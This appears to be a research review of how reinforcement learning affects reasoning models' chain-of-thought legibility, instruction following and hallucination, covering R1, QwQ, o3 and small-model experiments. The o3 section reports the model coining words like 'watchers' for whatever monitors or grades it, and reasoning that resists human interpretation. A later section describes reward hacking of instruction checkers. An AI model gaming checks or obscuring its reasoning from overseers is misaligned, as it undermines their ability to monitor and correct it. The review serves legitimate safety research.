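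Reasoning can also be easy to read without being what produced the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes causal importance (whether the answer depends on the reasoning) from verifiability (whether an outside reader could follow the steps to the same answer). The researchers measure causal importance by cutting the reasoning short at different points and checking how much the model's distribution over answers changes. Gibberish isn't verifiable, but it could still be causally important. Fine-tuning on a small set of good examples before reinforcement learning improved both properties, and so did rewarding them, without reducing accuracy. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that a KL penalty on the reasoning can make it reflect the model's output less faithfully.

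### Fourteen models on graduate science questions

In the 2025 study, Arun Jose looked for text with no recoverable meaning. He gave 14 models questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options to make them harder. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3 235B, and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. He compared them with DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1.

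GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, scored the reasoning for illegibility. In R1's output, text that scored 3 was somewhat condensed, and anything above 5 was difficult to follow. Passages that scored 7 or 8 were ungrammatical and mixed chemistry terms with unrelated words from several languages.

R1-Zero had an average score of 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78, while the models distilled from R1 averaged about 3.3. Every reasoning model except Claude sometimes wrote illegible reasoning and then gave a readable final answer. DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never did, so Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause. Reasoning usually began clearly and became less legible as it went on. Harder questions produced less legible reasoning, even after he adjusted for length.

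Jose then tested whether the illegible text was useful to the model. When he cut QwQ's reasoning at the first passage that scored 6 or more and made the model answer immediately, the number of wrong answers rose by 36%. However, across 100 samples per question, legibility had almost no overall correlation with correctness (r = 0.061). He concluded that QwQ made some use of the illegible text, but that illegible reasoning had no general advantage over readable reasoning.

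The first of these tests is weaker than it looks, because cutting the reasoning at the first unreadable passage also removes any readable reasoning after it. The model may have done worse only because it had less reasoning to work with.

### The same test on another host

DeepSeek released R1's weights, so many companies host the model and sell access to it. Jose used R1 through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to these companies, and the host Targon handled the requests in his main R1 test. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2026) repeated that test with the same code and judge but a different host, Novita. Both runs covered 100 questions with three samples each.

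| R1 on GPQA Diamond without answer options | Targon, original run | Novita, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Outputs scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Outputs scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The Targon column comes from data Jose shared. His paper reported that 29.4% of outputs scored 7 or more, a figure nostalgebraist could not reproduce. The discrepancy matters little to the comparison because no Novita output scored above 5. The judge criticised the three that scored 5 for repetition, convoluted explanations and chemical notation, but did not describe any gibberish.

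Novita's answers were better than Targon's, which suggests that Novita was not running a damaged copy of R1 that happened to write more clearly. With 300 outputs from each host, the rise in fully correct answers is small enough to be chance, but the fall in wrong answers, from 40.3% on Targon to 28.8% on Novita, is less likely to be. The difference was largest on the questions where Targon's output was least legible. On questions with an average score of 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Part of that gap is probably a selection effect, because a second run on Targon would also tend to do better on questions chosen because the first run went badly.

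Jose had recalled that the hosts returning legible reasoning were the ones marked as running quantised copies, which store weights at lower precision. That would have made the illegible output the more authentic. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita were both using 8-bit weights, so quantisation alone can't explain the difference.

Jose accepted that poor hosting had contaminated his results and that his paper did not properly support some of its claims. He said he should have compared the model's accuracy on different hosts instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He had also heard that the judge gave inflated scores to some reasoning that was hard to follow but legible, though he considered this a smaller problem.

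He still defends the two tests on QwQ as evidence that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. He thinks, but isn't confident, that the Qwen results depend less on the host. He also pointed out that illegible reasoning could help a model while still being worse than legible reasoning. nostalgebraist agreed, and had meant only that the illegible reasoning was no better than legible reasoning would have been.

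Later work has weakened the case for QwQ too. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning with open models and the limitations of using a language model as the judge. In one experiment, QwQ answered questions after being given complete chains of thought. It answered correctly more often when the chains were less legible, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length.

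The rerun did not include R1-Zero. DeepSeek reported, independently of Jose's data, that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it controlled how it ran the model. But DeepSeek gave no rate, and its complaint covered language mixing and poor formatting as well as incoherent text.

### How a hosting fault can resemble drift

The text a user sees depends on how a host runs the model as well as on how the model was trained. The host loads the weights, formats the prompt, calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary and samples one. A mistake in any of these steps can distort the probabilities. According to nostalgebraist, a badly configured host can make R1 lapse into "token soup", a jumble of words and fragments that looks almost randomly selected from the vocabulary.

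A small distortion can be enough, because there are so many unsuitable tokens to choose from. Suppose that sensible continuations share 99.9% of the probability, and the other 0.1% is spread evenly over 100,000 unsuitable tokens. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 1, the model picks an unsuitable token 0.1% of the time. At 1.3 it does so about 7% of the time, and at 1.5 about 32%. A fault that flattened the distribution by a similar amount would make the model pick unsuitable tokens about as often, even if the host reported a normal temperature.

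Errors also accumulate. If a fault inserts one stray token in every 5,000 on average, about 10% of 500-token answers will contain at least one, compared with 86% of 10,000-token chains of thought. The model then continues from text that includes each stray token, which can make further nonsense more likely.

A hosting fault could therefore produce most of the pattern Jose found. Reasoning would get worse as it went on, harder questions would suffer more because they prompt longer reasoning, and a chat model that writes short answers would seem almost unaffected. Adjusting for length wouldn't fully remove the effect of difficulty if nonsense tends to produce more nonsense. The return to clear prose in the final answer fits this explanation less well, although nostalgebraist had seen nonsense in R1's answers too.

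Drift caused by training is a property of the weights, so it should appear on every host that runs them correctly, but R1's severe illegibility did not appear on Novita. Training may still have made R1 more sensitive to a faulty host than DeepSeek-V3 was. Testing that would require running both models under the same fault, with outputs of equal length.

### The odd words in o3's reasoning

Hosting is much less likely to explain o3's unreadable chains of thought, because OpenAI runs the model itself and its researchers have studied copies saved during training. The main public account is *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, published on OpenAI's alignment blog. It examines part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training.

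o3's reasoning contains two kinds of strange language. The more conspicuous kind is words such as "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadows" and "vantage", which o3 sometimes repeats in long, ungrammatical runs. These words are common. 1a3orn (2025) notes in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* that "marinade" occurred 8,344 times as often in o3's reasoning about science questions as in ordinary human text.

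The other kind is easier to miss, because familiar words take on new meanings and a reader could misunderstand the reasoning without noticing anything odd. During training, o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to mean whatever might be monitoring or grading it. According to the OpenAI post, finding these terms took extensive manual review, because each is an ordinary word in a more or less grammatical sentence. In five tests of deceptive behaviour, o3 also used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". The name apparently comes from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and o3 applied it loosely to things connected with evaluation, deception or alignment.

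In the forum discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a co-author describes o3's reasoning as so non-linear and dependent on its own vocabulary that a single transcript can support several incompatible explanations of the model's actions. A chain of thought can therefore be hard to interpret even when each sentence makes sense.

### Explanations for o3's language

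OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used a KL penalty when training o3, so researchers have compared the predictions of different explanations for its unreadable chains of thought. These explanations also differ on whether a stronger penalty would have helped.

Perhaps o3's language drifted simply because nothing kept it fixed. An outcome reward doesn't depend on whether "watchers" keeps its usual meaning, so usage could change over training. If the new wording had no effect on reward, even a small KL penalty with a fixed reference would keep it near its original frequency at the optimum, as in the second version of the two-style example. Weak anchoring would then be a large part of the cause. If drift were the full explanation, forcing the model back to normal English would not reduce performance. 1a3orn doubts that it is, because such constraints seem to reduce performance slightly. But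 the best-known evidence for this reduction comes from DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language, and a model's choice of language may affect its accuracy more than an odd choice of English words does.

Alternatively, training might reinforce the new vocabulary because it is useful. A word such as "watchers" could stand for a complicated idea that would otherwise take a sentence. If so, removing such words should seriously harm performance, and a KL penalty strong enough to prevent them should reduce accuracy. This explanation is plausible for "watchers" and "scoreboard", but much less so for ten repetitions of "disclaim", which would be a wasteful code. The repetition might still help as filler, which 1a3orn suggests could push a failed line of reasoning further back in the context and make it easier for the model to start a new one.

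The repetition could also be a useless by-product of training. GRPO gives every token in a successful answer the same advantage, so it reinforces useless words along with the good reasoning around them. OpenAI has not said which algorithm it used, but assigning credit to individual tokens is difficult for any method that rewards only the final answer. Meta's report on CWM, a coding model, describes this process in a passage quoted in a comment on 1a3orn's post. Gibberish usually received lower rewards and declined early in reinforcement learning, but it could increase again later when some successful attempts happened to contain it. If o3's repetitions began this way, removing them should do little harm, and a KL penalty could have suppressed them with little loss in performance.

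Safety training may have caused some of the gibberish. Schoen has since argued, from transcripts saved at different stages, that the long repetitive runs appeared mainly after safety training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned the model on chains of thought. If so, the earlier reinforcement learning would have caused the shifts in meaning but not most of the gibberish, and its KL coefficient would have had little to do with the repetition. But some gibberish appeared before safety training, since a transcript from that stage in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* contains the phrase "overshadow parted illusions". nostalgebraist has also read samples from that stage and finds them harder to read than the reasoning of any other company's model.

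The frequency of the odd words is evidence against another suggestion, that o3 was hiding its reasoning from people. If it were, we would expect more of them in alignment tests, where a human is more likely to be checking. 1a3orn points out that "marinade" appeared at 6,943 times its normal frequency in those tests, slightly less often than in the science questions.

Comparisons with other models don't show what reinforcement learning does to reasoning on its own. Claude's reasoning is usually clear, but Anthropic has reportedly trained directly on the reasoning of earlier Claude models and used their output to prepare later ones. Published excerpts from GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, contain some of o3's odd words, but GPT-5 might have inherited them from a shared base model or from training on o3's output.

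The repeated filler is more likely a leftover habit or an effect of safety training than an efficient private language. Drift and usefulness are both plausible explanations for the words that gained new meanings. Only OpenAI could test this directly, by retraining o3 with several KL coefficients and tracking those words.

### Rewarding divergence in small models

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* varied the KL coefficient on models small enough to train outside the major AI labs. The project was part of the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. The researchers wanted to produce a model with useful but illegible reasoning to study. They started from versions of R1 distilled into Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and trained them with GRPO, mostly on GSM8K. To save computing power, they trained only a small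 set of added weights.

The KL coefficient took eight values: 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and their negatives. A negative coefficient turns the penalty into a reward for moving away from the reference model. This is a much stronger push than having no penalty, because the KL divergence has no upper limit. If the model is nearly certain to write a token to which the reference gives a one-in-a-million chance, that token adds about 13.8 to the divergence. With the KL term in the reward and a coefficient of −0.05, it would add 0.69 to the reward, so two such tokens would add more than a correct answer with a reward of 1.

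The models often earned this reward by solving the problem in clear English and then adding a long run of junk. In one example, the model worked out that a person's after-work activities took eight hours, repeated the answer several times, and then wrote an exclamation mark and a dollar sign over and over for hundreds of tokens. Junk placed after the solution increases divergence without interfering with the reasoning, so the models did not need to make the reasoning itself strange. When the researchers asked a model to explain the repetition, it only restated its solution.

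Even when a negative KL coefficient such as −0.05 rewarded divergence, models often remained legible after two passes through GSM8K if the researchers lowered the sampling temperature during training to 0.3. At that temperature a model almost never samples an unlikely token, so training has few strange outputs to reinforce. In the Ukrainian experiments, lowering the temperature similarly kept Llama from learning to use English, which worked better.

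High temperature was the most effective way to get nonsense into the reasoning itself. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for more random output, the models gradually put more emoji, code fragments and words from other languages in the middle of their sentences. Their accuracy on GSM8K stayed stable or improved. At a temperature of 1.3, or without the bonus, little or no nonsense appeared.

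Even without the bonus, the 1.5-billion-parameter model eventually wrote some nonsense when the researchers trained it at a temperature of 1.5 on about 64,000 problems from Big-Math, a larger and more difficult collection. It did this even when they sampled from it at a temperature of 1, so it had learned the behaviour during training. They could not explain why this run needed no bonus, or why a comparison model trained at a temperature of 1 was less readable on the questions it got wrong.

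The nonsense did not seem to help. The readable steps between the fragments contained all the necessary arithmetic, and the model appeared to have learned to ignore the rest. The researchers suggest confirming this in future work by training on the same outputs with the nonsense deleted. Some fragments, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in more than one independent run, so the nonsense wasn't completely random.

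They also tried to force compressed reasoning by rewarding outputs close to a set length. With a budget of 50 tokens on every problem, the 7-billion-parameter model mostly stopped doing useful calculations and adjusted its text to hit the target, sometimes by repeating a wrong answer. In a comment on the post, another researcher said that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning had been getting shorter, and that rewarding it for staying near 1,000 tokens led to rambling, half-coherent filler. He had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a length target could produce gibberish with no change to the KL penalty.

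These experiments show that a model can diverge very far from its reference model, as measured by KL, without its reasoning becoming illegible, because it can add junk at the end and leave the reasoning intact. They provide less evidence about the effects of a small KL penalty. The coefficients compared did not include zero, and for each one the researchers report accuracy and a measure of how well the model controls its wording, but not readability. So we don't know whether a coefficient of 0.1 gave clearer reasoning than 0.001, or whether a positive penalty would have prevented the nonsense at a temperature of 1.5. It might well have, because the reference model gives such tokens very low probability, so the penalty would strongly discourage them.

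### Can a weaker model use the reasoning?

Text can be grammatical and still skip steps that a reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, using 84,396 chains of thought that 12 open models produced on competition maths problems, graduate science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They showed increasingly long portions of correct chains to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. They call the average success rate over all these portions transfer utility, and it doesn't rely on a judge's opinion of whether the text looks readable.

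More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a rank correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate of the 12 at 81%, but its reasoning ranked eleventh for transfer. Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 were large exceptions to the pattern. They tied for third in accuracy, and their reasoning ranked first and third for transfer. With only 12 models, a few unusual ones can greatly affect the correlation.

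Length was more closely related to transfer, with a correlation of 0.68. GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought are short and omit steps that a small model can't fill in, while R1's are long and repetitive. Length doesn't fully explain the rankings, which changed only moderately when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for it.

On maths problems, small models were better at judging whether a chain of thought was correct when it came from a model with high transfer utility. On science questions, this advantage disappeared after controlling for length, probably because the small models lacked the factual knowledge to check the reasoning, however clearly it was written.

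This comparison does not isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because the 12 models differ in size, data and training method, and the study did not retrain any of them. Still, R1 ranked third despite its light anchoring, which is some evidence against the idea that light anchoring makes reasoning hard to follow. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 without reinforcement learning ranked tenth.

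## Instruction following after training on maths

DeepSeek-R1-Zero follows instructions far less reliably than R1. But R1-Zero never received R1's training in following instructions, so the gap doesn't show that reinforcement learning made R1-Zero worse at it. Other models could already follow instructions well when their reasoning training began, and many of them got worse. The largest declines came from supervised fine-tuning, which normally has no KL penalty. Prompting a model to reason can also lower its instruction-following score, even without any training.

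IFEval, a common test of instruction following, has 541 prompts, each with one to three requirements that a program can check. The requirements are of 25 types, including minimum lengths, compulsory keywords and bans on commas. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt for a job application letter that must end with an exact phrase and no words after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a suitable letter but failed because it put a full stop after the phrase. Scores depend on how strictly the program counts. The strictest version gives credit for a prompt only if the output meets every requirement exactly. Looser versions ignore small formatting differences or count each requirement separately.

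### Scores along DeepSeek's pipeline

*DeepSeek-R1* gives strict IFEval scores for R1-Zero, for R1 and for three intermediate models, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

| Model | Most recent training | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 46.6% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 71.7% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with the language reward | 72.0% |
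| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples | 78.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and human preferences | 83.3% |

R1-Zero's first reference was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so even the strongest KL penalty would only have kept R1-Zero at the level of instruction following the base model had learned from ordinary text. Dev1 scored 25 points higher after fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, which suggests that R1-Zero mainly lacked this training. To find out whether reinforcement learning also weakened instruction following, we would have to compare R1-Zero with its base model using the same prompt format.

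The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is a better test, because Dev1 could already follow instructions. The KL penalty in this stage was as weak as in R1-Zero's training. The stage greatly improved the model's maths and raised its IFEval score by 0.3 points, or about two prompts. In two broader tests, a language model judges answers to users' requests. Dev2 scored higher than Dev1 on AlpacaEval 2.0 (55.8, up from 50.1) and lower on ArenaHard (73.2, down from 77.0).

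In the final stage, DeepSeek kept most of the earlier settings but added general instructions and a preference reward for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The IFEval score rose by another 5.2 points. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty twice on models that could already follow instructions, and their IFEval scores did not fall either time.

### Losses after fine-tuning on reasoning examples

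*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared three instruction-tuned models with reasoning models built from them. On IFEval, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90.4% and the version distilled from R1 scored 78.7%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 81.0%, and s1-32B, the reasoning model built from it, scored 58.0%. In the third pair, both specialised in coding, the instruction-tuned model scored 80.0% and the reasoning model scored 57.1%.

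All three reasoning models came from supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning alone, so a weak KL penalty can't explain these losses. The training examples are a more likely cause than the lack of anchoring in this kind of fine-tuning, since Dev2 was also trained with very little anchoring and its IFEval score held steady. Another model wrote the examples, which mostly show how to solve problems and include few instructions about the form of the answer.

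IFEval contains general writing tasks, and reasoning models train mostly on maths, so some of the fall could come from the change of subject. Fu and colleagues therefore built MathIF, which attaches requirements to maths problems. Its 420 problems range from primary school to competition level, and each has one, two or three requirements. A program checks length, wording, format, and how the response begins or ends. The main score, hard accuracy, is the share of prompts on which the model meets every requirement, whether or not it solves the problem.

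Of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B scored highest, at 50.7%. Compliance was lower on harder problems. Qwen3-14B met every requirement on 71% of grade-school problems but only 20% of competition problems. Training history also mattered. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, scored 15.5%, while Qwen3-32B, a finished model of the same size, scored 43.8%. This gap resembles the one between R1-Zero and R1 and probably has the same explanation.

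### MathIF's own training runs

Fu and colleagues also trained four small Qwen models on about 40,000 maths problems. For fine-tuning, they used 18,000 correct solutions written by the larger QwQ-32B. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with an outcome reward, and one variant added 0.1 when the model marked off its reasoning with special tokens. The table gives hard accuracy on MathIF.

| Starting model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | GRPO only | GRPO with format reward |
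|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

They conclude that training for reasoning makes models slightly but consistently worse at following instructions. The direction is consistent for fine-tuning and for GRPO with the plain reward, but most of the differences are tiny. With GRPO alone, the four models met all the requirements on 2, 23, 4 and 8 fewer prompts out of 420. Only the drop of 23, for Qwen2.5-7B, is clearly larger than we would expect from chance.

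The starting models also had little instruction-following ability to lose. Their names lack the "Instruct" label that Qwen gives its instruction-tuned models, so they were apparently base models. After fine-tuning, each of the four met every requirement on 33 or 34 prompts. This looks like a floor, perhaps made up of prompts whose requirements a model can meet by accident. For example, a long solution satisfies "at least 500 words" even if the instruction had no effect.

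Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with weak anchoring as the main cause. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score more than GRPO did, and running GRPO after fine-tuning changed no model's result by more than three prompts. Changing only the reward reversed most of the drop in Qwen2.5-7B's score. The new reward gave extra credit for marking off the reasoning but none for following the user's instructions, so the gain may have come from a cleaner final answer. It also lowered the model's average on five maths benchmarks to 24.8%, compared with 28.4% under the plain reward.

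Fu and colleagues mostly used the default settings of VeRL, an open training library, and did not compare different KL coefficients, so their runs can't show whether a stronger penalty would have preserved instruction following on the 23 prompts.

### A smaller loss after training on tool use

In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), Yin, Sha and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, to reason before calling software tools, rewarding success on synthetic tasks. The model's score fell from 62.4% to 59.8% on IFEval and from 60.8% to 59.4% on ComplexBench, a harder test in which some requirements depend on others. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a fall of 2.6 points could be chance. The same training made the model invent non-existent tools far more often, so instruction following can stay fairly stable while another behaviour changes a great deal.

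Yin and colleagues used a KL penalty with a frozen reference in this run but do not state the coefficient. They also trained on tool calls, which require exact formatting and may have kept some of the instruction-following skill in use. The small loss therefore cannot be attributed to the penalty.

A KL penalty is also limited because training calculates it only on the prompts in the training set. In a run on maths, it compares the model with its reference on maths problems, but not on requests such as writing a letter without commas. It protects instruction following on those requests only indirectly, to the extent that the same parameters produce both kinds of answer. Two runs could therefore have equal KL divergence on maths and differ on IFEval.

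### Asking an untrained model to reason

Li and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning on its own by leaving the weights unchanged and prompting models to think step by step about the requirements before answering. IFEval scores fell for 13 of 14 models, and ComplexBench scores fell for all 14. On IFEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 63.6% to 57.7%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

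Reasoning helped with some requirements. When Claude reasoned before writing the application letter, it left out the full stop and passed. In other cases it planned the content carefully but forgot a word limit, or added a helpful translation to an answer that had to be in one language.

The proposed mechanism is a loss of attention to the requirements. Before a language model writes each token, it assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much each contributes. Li and colleagues identified the set $C$ of prompt tokens that state the requirements and calculated their average weight,

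$$\alpha=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$, averaged over the attention heads in a layer. They then compared α during the answer with and without reasoning. For most prompts it was lower with reasoning, and the drop was larger when reasoning made the answer worse than when it made it better.

Some of this drop is automatic, because attention weights sum to one over all visible tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens, each would receive 0.5%. After another 300 tokens of reasoning, each would receive 0.2%, even if the reasoning did no harm. The difference between helpful and harmful cases is better evidence, but it is still a correlation. Li and colleagues illustrate it with models of only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

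Fu and colleagues tested a related idea, that reasoning pushes the instructions too far from the answer. They repeated the requirements at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy on MathIF rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The weights did not change, so the model must already have been able to meet those extra requirements. Repetition barely helped Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, another model trained directly from a base model. The average share of requirements it met rose from 32.3% to 33.1%, as we would expect if it had never properly learned to meet them.

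The two studies disagree about whether longer reasoning reduces compliance. In MathIF, compliance falls as reasoning gets longer, but harder problems also produce longer reasoning, so difficulty could cause both. Fu and colleagues therefore made a small distilled model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. It met fewer requirements as they raised the number of extensions from two to eight. They also trained the same model further with different limits on output length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, hard accuracy rose from 17.1% to 19.0% and maths accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of 8,000, hard accuracy fell to 14.3% and maths accuracy rose to 39.8%. Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between length and compliance on their more general prompts. Longer reasoning may reduce compliance mainly when it is about a difficult problem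 and does not address the requirements.

### How much of the loss is in the weights?

Fully separating the effect of reasoning from the effect of changed weights requires scoring the model before and after training, each time with reasoning on and off. None of these studies reports all four scores for reinforcement learning on maths, but a rough comparison is possible for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Asking it to reason lowered its IFEval score by 5.9 points, more than twice the 2.6 points it lost after the tool-use training. If the trained model reasoned before answering, as it had learned to do, the reasoning alone could explain the loss.

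DeepSeek's models show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues scored DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model, at 85.2% on IFEval, or 84.3% when they told it to reason. R1, which shares its base model but had different later training, scored 83.3%. These gaps are too small to attribute to separate causes with any confidence, but they make a large permanent loss of instruction-following ability in the finished R1 unlikely.

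Scores from different papers are too inconsistent for finer comparisons. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) reports 73.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about ten points higher than Li and colleagues or Yin and colleagues found. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it reports 61.7%, against Li and colleagues' 30.9%. The scoring rules can't explain this difference, because Ren and colleagues gave credit only when an answer met every requirement, whereas Li and colleagues were more lenient and gave partial credit.

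One possible cause of the lower scores is that some programs check the reasoning as well as the answer. Li and colleagues describe a prompt for an Italian haiku without commas. When Claude reasoned first, its haiku met every requirement but failed the comma check, which they attribute to commas in the reasoning. That account may be incomplete, because the response passed the check for using only Italian even though Claude had reasoned in English. Whatever the explanation, a checking error like this lowers scores only for models that reason, so in the results it looks the same as damage from reasoning.

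### Rewarding compliance without a KL penalty

Ren and colleagues removed the KL penalty and changed the reward. If a weak penalty were enough to ruin instruction following, removing it should do more damage. They started with 3,000 instructions and added up to five requirements to each, one at a time. A program checked requirements that had definite rules, such as using only capital letters. A small classifier judged others, such as writing for a particular audience.

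They trained the classifier without labels from people or a stronger model. A response to an instruction that includes a requirement probably meets it, and a response to the same instruction without the requirement probably doesn't, so each pair supplied one positive and one negative example. The reward was the average score over all the requirements. They mixed in 4,501 maths problems and 1,929 science questions, with rewards for correct answers, and ran GRPO for 260 steps with the KL coefficient set to zero.

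R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 61.7% to 71.7% on IFEval, and a newer 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 improved from 79.7% to 87.1%. Some of this improvement comes from training on requirements similar to the test's, since many of the training requirements resemble those in IFEval. But the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 55.2% to 60.7% on ComplexBench, whose requirements were not in the training data. Its average over six reasoning and knowledge benchmarks stayed at 52.0%, with small losses on competition maths and small gains elsewhere.

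Changing the fine-tuning data helps too. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning that worked through users' requirements, and its IFEval score fell by only 1.6 points, from 73.9% to 72.3%. The three reasoning models that Fu and colleagues compared with their instruction-tuned originals had lost between 12 and 23 points. Those three models are larger and were trained differently, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that models get worse at following instructions when the new examples don't include that skill.

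These results show that a model can improve at following instructions without a KL penalty, but a penalty could still be useful in a run that rewards only maths. A developer who can't write a reward for every behaviour worth keeping might want a penalty for that reason.

*SEIF* (2026) also rewards compliance, but has one part of the system write new instructions during training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average over five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks barely changed, from 27.7% to 28.0%. Without a filter for impossible or contradictory instructions, the IFEval score was 3.2 points lower. The 2026 work on remedies still relies on small models like this one, so it is weak evidence of how well the strongest reasoning models of late 2026 follow instructions. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) measured other behaviours that instruction tuning teaches, including safe refusals and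 protecting privacy. These deteriorated whether the models learned to reason by fine-tuning, GRPO or distillation, which again suggests that the cause is not specific to the KL penalty.

A model rewarded for compliance can satisfy the checker with a poor answer. For example, if it must use a keyword three times, it can tack the word onto the end. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) proposes a reward, called CALIF, that is calibrated against the reference model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as the judge, CALIF's answers had an adjusted win rate of 78.1% over those from standard training on checkable instructions, counting ties as half a win. The researchers also set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty, and report that CALIF still reduced this kind of cheating. The reference model continued to influence training, however, because the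 reward calculation used its probabilities.

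## Hallucination and the loss of "I don't know"

A model hallucinates when it presents something false or invented as fact. Training on maths with an outcome reward might encourage this, because admitting ignorance earns no reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that models trained this way almost never said "I don't know" to questions that have no answer. The KL penalty was very small, but with the same penalty, most of the models learned to refuse such questions once the training data included some.

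Hallucination covers several failures. A model may misremember a fact, such as the year someone was born. It may make a false claim partway through its reasoning and build an answer on it. If it can call software tools, such as a calendar or a search engine, it may invent a tool or a tool's output. It may also answer when it should abstain, either because the question has no answer or because the model knows too little about it. Abstaining can prevent the other errors too. Tests usually measure only one of these failures. A test that counts only correct answers, for example, doesn't distinguish mistakes from refusals.

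Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models. Nobody can attribute this to a weak KL penalty without knowing OpenAI's KL settings, so the better evidence again comes from smaller models and from the way the reward is calculated.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing earns 0.05 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing is therefore the better policy whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

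The KL penalty limits how far training moves a model towards guessing. For a model that can only guess or abstain, the optimal policy's odds of guessing are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(0.05/β). This factor is 1.65 at β = 0.1 and about 5 × 10^21 at β = 0.001. If the reference model guesses 20% of the time, the trained model guesses 29% of the time at β = 0.1, 97% at β = 0.01 and practically always at β = 0.001.

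Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $c$. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p-(1-p)c$ on average, which is positive only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c$ = 0.25 the threshold is 20%. A guess with a 5% chance of being right now loses about 0.19 reward on average, so training discourages it. Guessing falls from 20% to about 4% at β = 0.1 and to practically zero at β = 0.001, because a smaller β lets the model move further in the direction the reward favours.

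The KL penalty would preserve less abstention in most training than it does when a guess has a 5% chance of being right, because developers choose problems that the model can often solve. Suppose the model is right half the time when it answers, and the reference model abstains on 30% of the problems. Answering then earns 0.5 more reward on average than abstaining, and abstention falls to 0.3% even at β = 0.1. Keeping abstention above 15% would take a β of about 0.56, which would also prevent much of the learning.

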